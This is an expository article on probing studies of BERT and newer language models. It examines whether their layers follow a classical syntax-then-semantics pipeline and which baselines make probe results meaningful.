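Suppose the probes on a four-layer network score 80, 90, 92, 95 and 95 at layers 0 to 4. The gains are 10, 2, 3 and 0, which add up to 15. The expected layer is

(1 × 10 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 15 = 23/15 ≈ 1.5

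The average deliberately excludes the 80 points from layer 0 and the 5 points that no probe in the series scores. The expected layer is therefore roughly the depth at which a probe first gets an example right, among examples that need some context and that a probe in the series can get right.

So for some tasks the expected layer describes only a small part of the data. In the table, BERT's layers add 26 points to relation classification but fewer than 5 to entity labelling, because the name alone is usually enough to label an entity. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0. Their finding that part of speech comes early in BERT therefore applies only to words whose tags could not be predicted from the word alone.

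The two measures also use different data, since the mixing weights come entirely from the training examples and the differential scores from held-out ones. Agreement between them is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone.

### The order of the tasks

The order in which linguistic properties emerged across BERT-large's layers broadly matched the order of a language-processing pipeline. Part of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Grammar came before meaning, and properties that depend on a word's immediate neighbours tended to come before those that can link distant parts of a text.

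Entities are harder to place in this order. The paper's abstract lists them between parsing and semantic roles, as in the classical pipeline, but *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) puts them before dependency parsing when summarising the same findings. Their position is ambiguous because many names need only a little context, so much of the gain comes in layer 1, while gains on the remaining names continue far up the network, and an average of the two groups describes neither very well.

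Some tasks were also easier to locate in specific layers than others. For the syntactic tasks, both the mixing weights and the gains were concentrated in a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to equal across layers and the score rose gradually through nearly the whole network, so BERT has no specific layer or region for these properties. The researchers left open whether BERT struggles to represent them or whether information about meaning is inherently harder to locate.

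The measures located this processing in different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, which let a probe get many answers right. In their account, only the difficult examples need the later layers. The largest mixing weights tended to be at or just after the last layers that still improved the score, which makes sense if a probe with access to all layers gives more weight to those where the difficult examples have been resolved too.

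The explanation is plausible, but it means that a statement such as "BERT does part-of-speech tagging in layer 4" is unclear unless it names the measure used. The order of the tasks is a more robust finding than the location of any one task.

BERT-base, which has half as many layers as BERT-large, showed the same general order. A given task tended to appear at about the same relative depth in both networks, which the researchers call a stretching effect. The larger network seems to do everything more gradually. This doesn't quite fit a very literal idea of a pipeline, in which tagging would take a fixed number of steps and BERT-large could finish it at the same layer as BERT-base, with more layers left for the rest.

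### Sentences that break the order

Averages can hide variation between sentences, so the researchers also followed individual sentences through the layers. They used OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text that has labels for five of the eight tasks on the same sentences. For each sentence, they collected the predictions of P^(0), P^(1) and so on to see how the labels changed as the probes gained access to more layers. The labels change very little in most sentences, so the researchers used a rough rule to find ambiguous ones.

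One example from Tenney, Das and Pavlick begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". In sports English, to smoke a team is to beat it badly, so "toronto" here means a baseball team. Probes given only the lowest layers labelled it as a place. According to the researchers' conference poster, the probes settled on Toronto's semantic role, the thing that got smoked, by layer 2 or 3. The entity label changed from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. A classical pipeline would have fixed the entity type before assigning the role.

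The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". "China Today" is the name of a broadcaster, but both BERT models in the study convert all text to lower case, which removes the capital letters that would be the most obvious clue. At first the probes labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, the role probes began to favour "china today" as the agent, meaning the one that blacked out the interview.

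The corrections in this sentence follow the pipeline's order, from tag to entity to role. However, the probes had provisional answers at every level, including the role, before the tag had settled, which would not happen in a pipeline.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick conclude that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information. The Toronto sentence is compatible with that, but the timing alone does not establish it, because words such as "playoffs" and "hits" could have changed the entity label directly rather than through the semantic role. The labels also come from separately trained probes, so a change from one layer to the next is not quite the same as BERT revising a decision. Sentences picked for their ambiguity can show that such reversals happen, but not how common they are.

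The researchers describe the work as exploratory and note that it covers only one kind of network. They also repeat the usual cautions that a pattern may be present even if a probe fails to find it, and that finding it does not reveal how the network uses it. They recommend combining probes with tests of the model's behaviour. The paper's title, which is what most people remember, is much bolder than these caveats.

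### The same order in Dutch

De Vries and colleagues tested whether the order was specific to English. They probed BERTje, a BERT model trained on Dutch, and mBERT, a version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers. They again used non-linear probes, which they applied to part of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference in Dutch data.

Both models showed roughly the same order as English BERT. For both part of speech and dependencies, the researchers used two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from newspapers, and the mixing weights hardly differed between them. This is reassuring, but it tests only a change of genre, because both datasets follow the same annotation rules.

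The mixing weights also peaked in an earlier layer of mBERT than of BERTje in every task. BERTje's probes relied more on layer 0 than mBERT's did, except in coreference. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this is because mBERT shares its word pieces among many languages, so a piece's starting vector carries less information about its use in Dutch.

In both models the weights fell again towards the top layers. The researchers think this is because BERT has to turn its final vectors back into particular words, so it gives up some of the generalisations it made in earlier layers. Adding the last layers to the cumulative probes improved the score little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Since those probes still had access to all the earlier layers, the researchers attribute the losses to overfitting.

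Their closer look at part of speech gives stronger evidence against the idea of neat stages. They trained a separate probe on each of the 13 layers, counting layer 0, of both models. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes gave the right tag. The researchers examined how the mistakes on the other 1,720 words changed from layer to layer.

For most closed word classes, such as pronouns and determiners, which rarely gain new members, scores rose over about the first six layers and then stayed level. Scores for several open classes, especially adjectives and adverbs, fell again in the later layers. Verb scores kept improving through more layers than noun scores. Probes on the upper layers confused nouns with adjectives far more often than probes on the lower layers, but mistook proper nouns for pronouns less often. A single overall accuracy for each layer would hide most of these differences,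 because gains on some words cancel out losses on others.

The predicted tag for a single word could change between layers and then change back. In the phrase "het Duitstalig taalgebied" (the German-language area), the BERTje probes correctly tagged "Duitstalig" as an adjective in the first layers, as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and as an adjective again after layer 9. A word that names a language has something in common with a proper noun, so the middle layers may have been grouping it by meaning.

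De Vries and colleagues conclude that the pipeline order holds between tasks, but that the information for a single task is spread across the network. They advise combining several layers instead of relying on the one with the best average score. Part of speech is the easiest of these tasks to examine word by word, and they did not check whether information for the other tasks is spread as unevenly.

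### The claim since then

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the expected layer to the structural probe to find the order in which BERT builds a parse tree. In simple sentences such as "The film received positive reviews from critics", the links inside short phrases had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This held in both BERT-base and BERT-large, so the progression from local to global seems to occur within syntax as well.

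Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, describe syntax followed by semantics as the emerging consensus about language models. Their own results for DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger than BERT at 671 billion weights, support it only in part. They compared the vectors of whole sentences without training a classifier. Sentences with the same grammatical pattern were already similar in the early layers, while sentences with the same meaning became most similar in the central layers. Syntax therefore appeared first, but the grammatical similarity persisted through the later layers instead of being replaced by similarity in meaning.

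Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) rejected the pipeline interpretation even for BERT, because the order of the tasks can change with the choice of examples. They had reproduced the expected-layer results on BERT-base in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*.

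## What the pipeline order depends on

Slobodkin and colleagues argue that a task may appear early or late because of how far apart its relevant words are, and not only because of its type. BERT may need more layers to connect distant words.

### Distance between words

They define context length as the smallest number of tokens a model has to process to make a prediction. In practice, they measure the distance from the first token in the labelled spans to the last. Suppose every word is one token in "Marie Curie told the students that she had isolated radium". The entity "Marie Curie" then has a context length of 1, because its two words are neighbours, and linking "she" to "Marie Curie" has a context length of 6.

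The researchers probed BERT-base on seven of the eight edge probing tasks, leaving out part of speech. They first calculated expected layers from short examples only, then added longer and longer ones. As they did so, the expected layer rose for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations.

They then sorted the test examples into ranges of context length (0 to 2, 3 to 5 and so on) and compared tasks within each range. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range. But dependencies of length 9 or more had a higher expected layer than entities of length 3 to 5.

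An invented example shows how the same reversal can happen when both tasks have short and long examples. Suppose the overall expected layer is simply the average over examples:

| Context length | Expected layer, dependencies | Expected layer, entities | Share of dependencies | Share of entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 4 | 20% | 90% |
| Long | 6 | 7 | 80% | 10% |
| Overall | 5.4 | 4.3 | 100% | 100% |

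In an example of Simpson's paradox, dependencies come one layer earlier than entities in both rows but 1.1 layers later overall, because most of the dependencies are long and most of the entities are short.

A task's overall expected layer can therefore lie anywhere between its lowest and highest values across the length ranges. If these intervals overlap for two tasks, either task can come first. By choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 rankings of the seven tasks, including one that puts entities after semantic roles and relations. Many of these mixes would never occur in ordinary text. The measurements also still rule out most of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks.

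The researchers recommend comparing tasks at matched lengths. One way is to report the expected layer for each length range separately. Another is to impose one task's mix of lengths on both:

gap = Σ_c P(c | A) · (E_B(c) − E_A(c))

Here P(c | A) is the share of task A's examples in length range c, and E_A(c) and E_B(c) are the expected layers of tasks A and B in that range. If the dependencies in the table had the same mix of lengths as the entities, their overall expected layer would be 3.3, one layer below the entities'. On the real data, matching the lengths made one gap more than 50 times larger, shrank another by 86% and reversed the order of some pairs of tasks.

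This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that don't match lengths, but it does not refute the classical order. At matched lengths, dependencies come before entities, as in the classical pipeline. In the researchers' other detailed example, constituents come before semantic roles in every length range, which also fits the pipeline.

Their measure of length is also crude. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a single word with a context length of 0, although the reader needs "playoffs" to recognise it as a team. Some tasks also partly depend on distance. Coreference often links distant expressions, so a late average may describe it correctly in ordinary text, but the average doesn't show whether coreference comes late because it concerns meaning or because the words are far apart.

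Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, had already found that, within a single task, later layers matter much more when the sentence is harder. They hid the verb in each sentence and trained probes on BERT-base's layers to predict whether it should be singular or plural. When no misleading noun stood between the subject and the verb, which were 1.5 words apart on average, accuracy rose only from 90.9% at layer 1 to 95.7% at layer 8. With one noun of the opposite number in between, and an average distance of 5.2 words, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 75.7%. A score below 50% suggests that the probe was following the wrong noun. Distance and the number of misleading nouns increased together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

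### Surface, syntax and meaning

Jawahar and colleagues are better known for another experiment, which people often cite alongside the pipeline paper. They trained a separate probe on each of BERT-base's 12 layers for the ten sentence-level tasks from Conneau and colleagues. They concluded that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. These are their results:

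| Task | Type | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2% | 69.5% |
| Which word occurs | surface | 4 | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| Depth of parse tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Top-level constituents | syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Swapped neighbouring words | syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Number of subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 84.0% |
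| Number of object | semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| Replaced noun or verb | semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 65.2% |

The table clearly shows the surface tasks peaking early, but the rest of the conclusion is hard to see in it. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) called the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task did best at the last layer.

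In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the pattern statistically. They gave surface tasks rank 1, syntactic tasks rank 2 and semantic tasks rank 3, then compared these ranks with the best layers using Kendall's τ. This measure is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and approaches 1 as they agree:

τ = (C − D) / √(n₁ · n₂)

C is the number of task pairs in the predicted order, and D is the number in the reverse order. The denominator adjusts for ties, where n₁ is the number of pairs that differ in type and n₂ is the number that differ in best layer. For all ten tasks, τ was 0.596, a moderate correlation. Without the surface tasks, it fell to 0.269. The remaining tasks form 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, of which 8 are in the predicted order, 3 are reversed and 4 are tied. When the researchers allowed only one task per layer,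 the correlation without the surface tasks was 0.049.

But the weak correlation depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that tense and number are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If we move the three tense and number tasks to the syntactic group, no pair is reversed, and τ for syntax and semantics rises from 0.269 to 0.60. Only two semantic tasks then remain, which is too few to establish an order, but the low figure is also poor evidence against one.

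The layer with the highest probe accuracy is an unstable summary. Accuracy on tense varied by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11, so its peak at layer 9 means very little. The best layer also depends on the baseline. For the number of the object, accuracy was highest at layer 7, but the advantage over an untrained BERT was largest at layer 1. Correcting for what a probe can learn by itself can also change which of two layers scores higher.

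### Why the two pipeline measures disagree

Niu and colleagues also re-analysed the results of Tenney, Das and Pavlick, this time using Pearson's correlation (r) to compare each task's position in the pipeline with its centre of gravity and its expected layer. For the centre of gravity, r was 0.319 (p = 0.44), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear 44% of the time if the two were unrelated. For the expected layer, r was 0.933 (p = 0.0005).

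The first result is weak evidence for or against a pipeline, because with only eight tasks, r has to exceed about 0.7 to reach the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

Niu and colleagues distrust the second result, though it looks like strong support, because the expected layer also reflects how widely a task's gains are spread across layers. If a task gained equally at each of BERT-large's 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, which is high for this measure. Relations and proto-roles, the last tasks in the ordering they used, have no clear location in BERT. They found that the concentration of gains also correlated strongly with pipeline position (r = −0.869). Later tasks tended to have more evenly spread gains, which by itself could make them look deeper.

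The same effect helps explain why the two measures disagree. Equal mixing weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, which is low because most tasks rely mainly on higher layers. A task with an even spread therefore looks late by its expected layer and fairly early by its centre of gravity.

Niu and colleagues also argue that layer numbers are only ranks, so averaging them is a statistical fallacy. This seems too strict, since the layers are consecutive steps of computation, and the average at least describes how many layers a probe needs. Their more serious objection is that cumulative scores sometimes fall when a layer is added, as they did in the Dutch study, so the change in score must also reflect how well the probe learns from its training data.

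They find the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive because it fits equally well with a network in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

### GridLoc

To get a more detailed picture, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc, which shows both the layers and the words it draws on. The mixing weights in the original study were the same for every sentence, whereas GridLoc calculates new ones each time. It works in three steps:

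1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum is one vector for that layer.
2. The probe gives each layer a weight for this particular sentence and adds up the layer vectors accordingly.
3. An MLP predicts the label from the result.

These weights are a form of attention, which BERT also uses. The researchers applied GridLoc to BERT-base on the same ten tasks. They trained the probe with 20 random seeds, which set its starting weights, and recorded the attention weights after each of 30 passes through the training data.

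The surface tasks again drew on lower layers, but syntactic and semantic tasks were hard to tell apart by layer. Across all runs, the correlation with the pipeline order was 0.503 for the ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the largest weight also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. This variation also depended on the random seed. In the task of detecting swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

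The choice of words was much more stable. For most sentences, GridLoc concentrated on the same token at every layer, and the choice usually made linguistic sense. It used the verb or the word piece carrying the verb's ending to predict tense, and the conjunction between clauses to detect whether they had been swapped.

The exception was the depth of the parse tree, for which GridLoc used different kinds of words at different layers. On average, prepositions received the most weight around layer 3, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that part-of-speech information, which belongs to a single stage of the pipeline, is spread across BERT's layers, but say it is unclear how the pattern relates to tree depth.

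GridLoc's results are hard to interpret because researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that randomly permuting a model's attention weights often barely changed its output. Niu and colleagues argue that attention is generally a good guide to which features matter, and that it avoids overfitting because it is not the target of training. But GridLoc learns its attention weights by minimising the same prediction error as the rest of the probe, so they can overfit too, and the variation between seeds could come from the probe rather than BERT. That variation is still good evidence against trusting a layer profile from a single run, but it is weaker evidence about how BERT is organised.

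### Training on shuffled sentences

A more radical test is to train a network on text with scrambled word order, which removes information that a pipeline would need. English grammar depends heavily on word order, so a probe should find much less syntax in such a network.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained several copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia. They shuffled the individual words in each sentence for one copy, and for others they shuffled short chunks of words, keeping each chunk intact. Another copy was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words tend to occur together. The researchers then froze the networks, gave them ordinary sentences and trained probes to find the grammatical dependencies.

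| Text used to train the network | Links found, MLP probe | Links found, linear probe | Correct verb form, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0% | 66.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled in four-word chunks | 85.6% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 79.4% | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 80.1% | 57.3% | 65.4% |

The first two columns of scores are for newspaper text. With four-word chunks, the probes did almost as well as on the normal network. They did worse with fully shuffled text, but the MLP probe still found nearly 80% of the links.

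For the last column, Sinha and colleagues hid a verb and checked whether the network gave the correct form, singular or plural, a higher probability than the incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. The normal network did far better than the others on this test, which needs no trained probe. On another set of sentences, in which random words replaced the originals, the normal and fully shuffled networks scored about the same (68.7% and 68.1%), though results varied widely between training runs.

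The random-word network is the most worrying case for probing. It could not have learned grammar from its training text, yet an MLP probe found 80% of the links in its vectors. The probe was trained on almost 40,000 parsed sentences, so the grammar in the result may come largely from the probe.

Sinha and colleagues also used the ten tasks from the surface-to-semantics study. The normal network beat all the altered ones on only three tasks, which were detecting swapped neighbouring words, identifying top-level constituents and detecting swapped clauses. They probed only the last layer, so they did not test the pipeline order. But their results make it harder to argue that a network with a good score on a syntax task has learned the syntax that a classical pipeline would use.

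The shuffled networks still had some information about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that Sinha's group shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed in sequence. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves some original neighbours together. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time on the normal network, 72% on the fully shuffled one and 50% on a network with no information about position.

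When they compared dependency links by length, the shuffled network came closest to the normal one on links between neighbouring words. Since many links are short, an overall score can hide a larger loss on the long ones. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the shuffled network was clearly worse on some tasks even after further training on normal text. One task was to work out who "he" and "him" refer to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him".

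### Becoming decodable and being computed

Even if every probing study found the same order, that would not show that the network works as a pipeline. Suppose a probe can read part of speech from layer 3 and semantic roles from layer 8. In a pipeline, the network would use the parts of speech to compute the roles. But it could also use the words to compute each one separately, with the roles taking more steps, and the probes would give the same results.

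The layer at which a property becomes decodable may also differ from the layer at which the network computes it. The network could compute a property early but store it in a form that the probe cannot decode until a later layer. Conversely, an MLP probe could do part of the computation itself, so the property would seem to appear earlier than it does.

### Evidence from newer models

The broadest support for some kind of layer order comes from the 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues. In 56 studies that compared layers, probes most often read syntax best from the middle of the network. The studies usually found that syntax was weaker in other layers rather than absent, and the reviewers favour a gradual, overlapping change over a strict pipeline. They also note that studies differ in where they draw the line between middle and upper layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites research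 suggesting that newer models such as Llama and OLMo shift from surface features to more abstract ones earlier than older networks do.

The order within syntax does not seem to be universal. *Derivational Probing* found that BERT forms small phrases before linking them to the main verb. In GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, it found that the two kinds of structure had nearly the same expected layer. This may reflect a limit of the method, which tracks how structure develops across layers but not how GPT-2 builds it word by word.

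The study also tested whether this order was related to BERT's mistakes. The task was to choose "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" over the same sentence with "avoids". When BERT-base failed, the links to the main verb tended to appear too early, and when BERT-large failed, they tended to appear too late. The researchers suggest that there is a best time to form these links. This finding is tentative because BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentence pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

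Acevedo and colleagues found that sentences with the same meaning became most similar in DeepSeek-V3's central layers. They also tested whether syntax and meaning can be separated. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to isolate syntax, and the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to isolate meaning. They then removed the direction of each average from the sentence vectors. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, but removing syntax made paraphrases noticeably less similar.

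We might expect this asymmetry if the model built meaning on top of syntax, but the researchers altered vectors they had already collected and did not run the rest of the model on the altered versions. The result therefore concerns how the model stores the two kinds of information, not whether it uses one to compute the other. Syntax could also appear early without any parsing, because most words have a usual part of speech, so two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech may already look similar. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models gave broadly similar results, although meaning peaked earlier in Gemma and then dipped.

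In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (September 2026), Liu, Srinivasan and Penn revive the stronger claim that syntax comes before meaning. They used no trained probe, which avoids many of the objections Penn helped raise in 2022. They examined the lengths of token vectors and the angles between them in BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They call a token a magnet if the angles between it and other vectors predict the lengths of those vectors. Vectors that point in a similar direction to the magnet tend to be short if it is repelling and long if it is attracting.

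In the early layers of all five models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "to". The correlation between magnet strength and word type reached about 0.8, then declined in deeper layers. This pattern does not depend on a probe's training, but it may not reveal much syntactic processing, because function words can usually be recognized from the word alone.

Liu and colleagues also trained separate copies of BERT to tag parts of speech and to judge whether a text is positive or negative. They then replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen vectors.

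| Vectors set to zero | Tagging accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, repelling magnets | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Layer 1, random tokens | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Layer 12, attracting magnets | 90.2% | 69.6% |
| Layer 12, random tokens | 92.9% | 90.4% |

The early magnets mattered more for tagging and the late ones more for sentiment, as the researchers had predicted. But the two tasks are not equally sensitive to losing a function word, because a tagger has to label "the" itself, while a sentiment classifier can often do without it. Setting a vector to zero also deletes all the information in it, including which word it stands for. To show that BERT builds meaning from syntax, an experiment would have to change only the syntactic information in an early layer and find that the later representation of meaning changed as a result.

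## Baselines: chance, word lookup and untrained networks

A probe found 87% of grammatical links using normal RoBERTa and 80% using a copy trained on random words, which makes the 87% much less impressive. Likewise, a probe's 97% accuracy on parts of speech using BERT means little until we know what the probe, or a simpler method, would score without BERT.

Researchers compare a probe's accuracy with several baselines. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to beat, with invented scores for a task with 17 parts of speech. The last row is an upper bound.

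| Comparison | Invented accuracy | What a higher probe score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 6% | Random guessing |
| Majority class | 20% | Always answering "noun" |
| Most frequent label for each word | 90% | Knowing only each word's usual label |
| Static word embeddings | 92% | Knowing only how each word typically behaves |
| Same network with random weights | 94% | Learning the task from traces of words that any random network passes on |
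| A different trained network | 96% | Reading only what other trained networks carry too |
| Model trained directly on the task | 98% | (Upper bound) |

The 97% accuracy beats every baseline, by margins ranging from 91 points to 1. Which margin matters depends on the claim. For example, saying that BERT learned about parts of speech requires higher accuracy than the random network's, but not higher than ELMo's.

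### Chance and the most common answer

With k classes, random guessing scores 1/k on average. This is rarely a useful baseline because most datasets have more examples of some classes than others, so always guessing the most common class scores higher.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used a baseline of this kind to test whether language models carry information about words they will write later. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the token a model would produce up to eight positions ahead. At eight positions, the probes did no better at any layer of the three models than a baseline that used only token frequency. The probes had only 1,000 training sequences, so they may have missed information that more data would have revealed.

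Searching many activations for the best one raises the chance level, just as reporting only the best layer does. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) searched language models for single activations whose sign separates the words for a concept, such as animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. An activation unrelated to the concept would score 0.5, but the best activation for a random set of 50 tokens could reach about 0.65. A fair baseline therefore has to include the same search.

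### Looking up the word

The word lookup baseline doesn't use the network. It gives each word the label that word has most often in the probe's training data. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that this baseline is 89.9% accurate on newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. A network's use of context can therefore improve on the baseline by only about 10 percentage points on this task.

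Supertagging, another task in the same paper, leaves more room for a probe to improve on word lookup. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it, for example whether a verb takes an object. The dataset has 1,327 supertags, and word lookup gets only 71.6% right.

Static word embeddings are a slightly harder baseline to beat. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors, so a probe can label a word that was missing from its training data. The network's own embedding layer, layer 0, can serve as this baseline. Nalagatla and colleagues detected 175 concepts by counting how many activations had the expected sign, without training a probe. They measured AUC, the probability that a word belonging to the concept scores higher than one that does not. In Google's Gemma 3-4B, the average AUC was 0.9989 at layer 26 and 0.9996 in the embeddings, so the information found in the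 deep layer was already present in the network's input vectors.

For whole texts, researchers can train a classifier on word counts as a baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe to beat such a classifier by at least 10 percentage points in one of its tests.

### Why untrained networks score high

A network with random weights is a harder baseline to beat than word lookup. A probe can use the network's vectors even though the network has not been trained.

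Suppose we give every word a random vector of 1,000 numbers. Any two of these vectors will be almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically within a few hundredths of zero, so each vector identifies its word. A probe can learn which vectors belong to nouns and which to verbs. When Zhang and Bowman trained a probe on random word vectors, it got about 90% of the part-of-speech tags right, the same as word lookup.

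The layers above then mix in the neighbouring words. Random weights scramble this information but destroy surprisingly little of it, so the vector for "play" differs consistently between "will play" and "the play". With enough labelled examples, the probe itself can learn that one pattern means a verb and the other a noun.

Probes can also beat chance on untrained copies of large modern networks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added an artificial vector to the activations of one of nine sentences in a prompt. They trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the vector of the prompt's last token. On an untrained copy of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. The artificial vector was four times as large as a typical activation vector, so ordinary words may have a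 weaker effect on the last token's vector.

### The advantage of training appears with less data

Zhang and Bowman tested which training task teaches a network the most syntax. They trained LSTMs, which read words in order and update a memory at each one, on up to 63 million sentences of news text. Each network learned one of four tasks: predicting the next word, translating into German, reproducing the input sentence or predicting the neighbouring sentences. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on 1%, 10% or 100% of the labelled sentences.

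The table compares the paper's largest language model, which combines a forward and a backward network, with the better of two untrained networks. Each score comes from the best layer above the word vectors.

| Labelled data for the probe | Tags, trained | Tags, untrained | Tags, word lookup | Supertags, trained | Supertags, untrained | Supertags, word lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9% | 93.8% | 89.9% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
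| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

Training the network raises the probe's part-of-speech accuracy by only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but by 20 points when it is trained on 1% of the data (fewer than about 500 sentences). The trained network's vectors already group words in a useful way, so the probe needs only a few examples. With an untrained network, the probe has to learn the groups itself.

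The untrained network also falls below word lookup in the last row. With so few examples, the probe can't learn to use the traces of neighbouring words, and those traces make the word itself harder to identify. So the order of strictness in the first table usually holds, but not always, and researchers should fit every baseline on the same amount of data as the probe.

The amount of data used to train a probe can change which of two networks scores higher. With all the data, probes for part-of-speech tags scored 93.1% on the best network trained to reproduce its input and 93.8% on the untrained network. With 1% of the data, the scores were 82.3% and 74.5%. A researcher who had seen only the first pair of scores might have concluded that training a network to reproduce its input teaches it nothing about parts of speech.

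To check their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. The probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. The trained networks did better on tags despite preserving less information about which words were nearby, so they must have been doing more than passing the words along.

In the untrained networks, the first layer scored about 3.5 points higher than the second on part-of-speech tags. The lower layers held more information about immediate neighbours, and the upper layers held relatively more about distant words. This matters for the pipeline debate because a property that depends on nearby words can peak in an early layer even if the network has learned nothing. The networks were two-layer LSTMs, so the finding may not carry over to BERT, but an untrained copy is an obvious control for any claim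 about the order of layers.

### Random sentence encoders

Untrained networks also do well on sentences. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) combined pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors using only random weights. Their simplest method multiplied each word's vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. Another used an echo state network, a recurrent network with random weights in which the influence of earlier words gradually fades.

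On ten practical tasks, such as judging sentiment, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random method by 1.7 points on average. Skip-Thought was 0.4 points worse than the best random method, though it was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. The researchers also tried the ten probing tasks from Conneau and colleagues, five of which are shown here:

| Task | Random matrix | Echo state network | InferSent | Skip-Thought |
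|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word occurs | 97.1% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 79.9% |
| Tense | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Top-level constituents | 71.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 82.1% |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 49.8% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Swapped clauses | 54.1% | 60.3% | 65.8% | 68.9% |

The methods score similarly on tense, because the verb usually reveals it. The random matrix ignores word order, so it detects swapped neighbouring words only at chance level. The untrained echo state network reads words in order and beats InferSent on that task.

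Wieting and Kiela also found that probe accuracy depends on the size of the vector. When they pooled the original 300-dimensional word vectors, the probe identified top-level constituents 62.7% of the time. When they first multiplied the word vectors by a random matrix to get 4,096 dimensions, accuracy rose to 71.3%. The random matrix adds no information about language, but a longer vector loses less in pooling and gives the probe more weights to fit. They therefore recommend a random baseline with as many dimensions as the network under study.

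### A significance test against random networks

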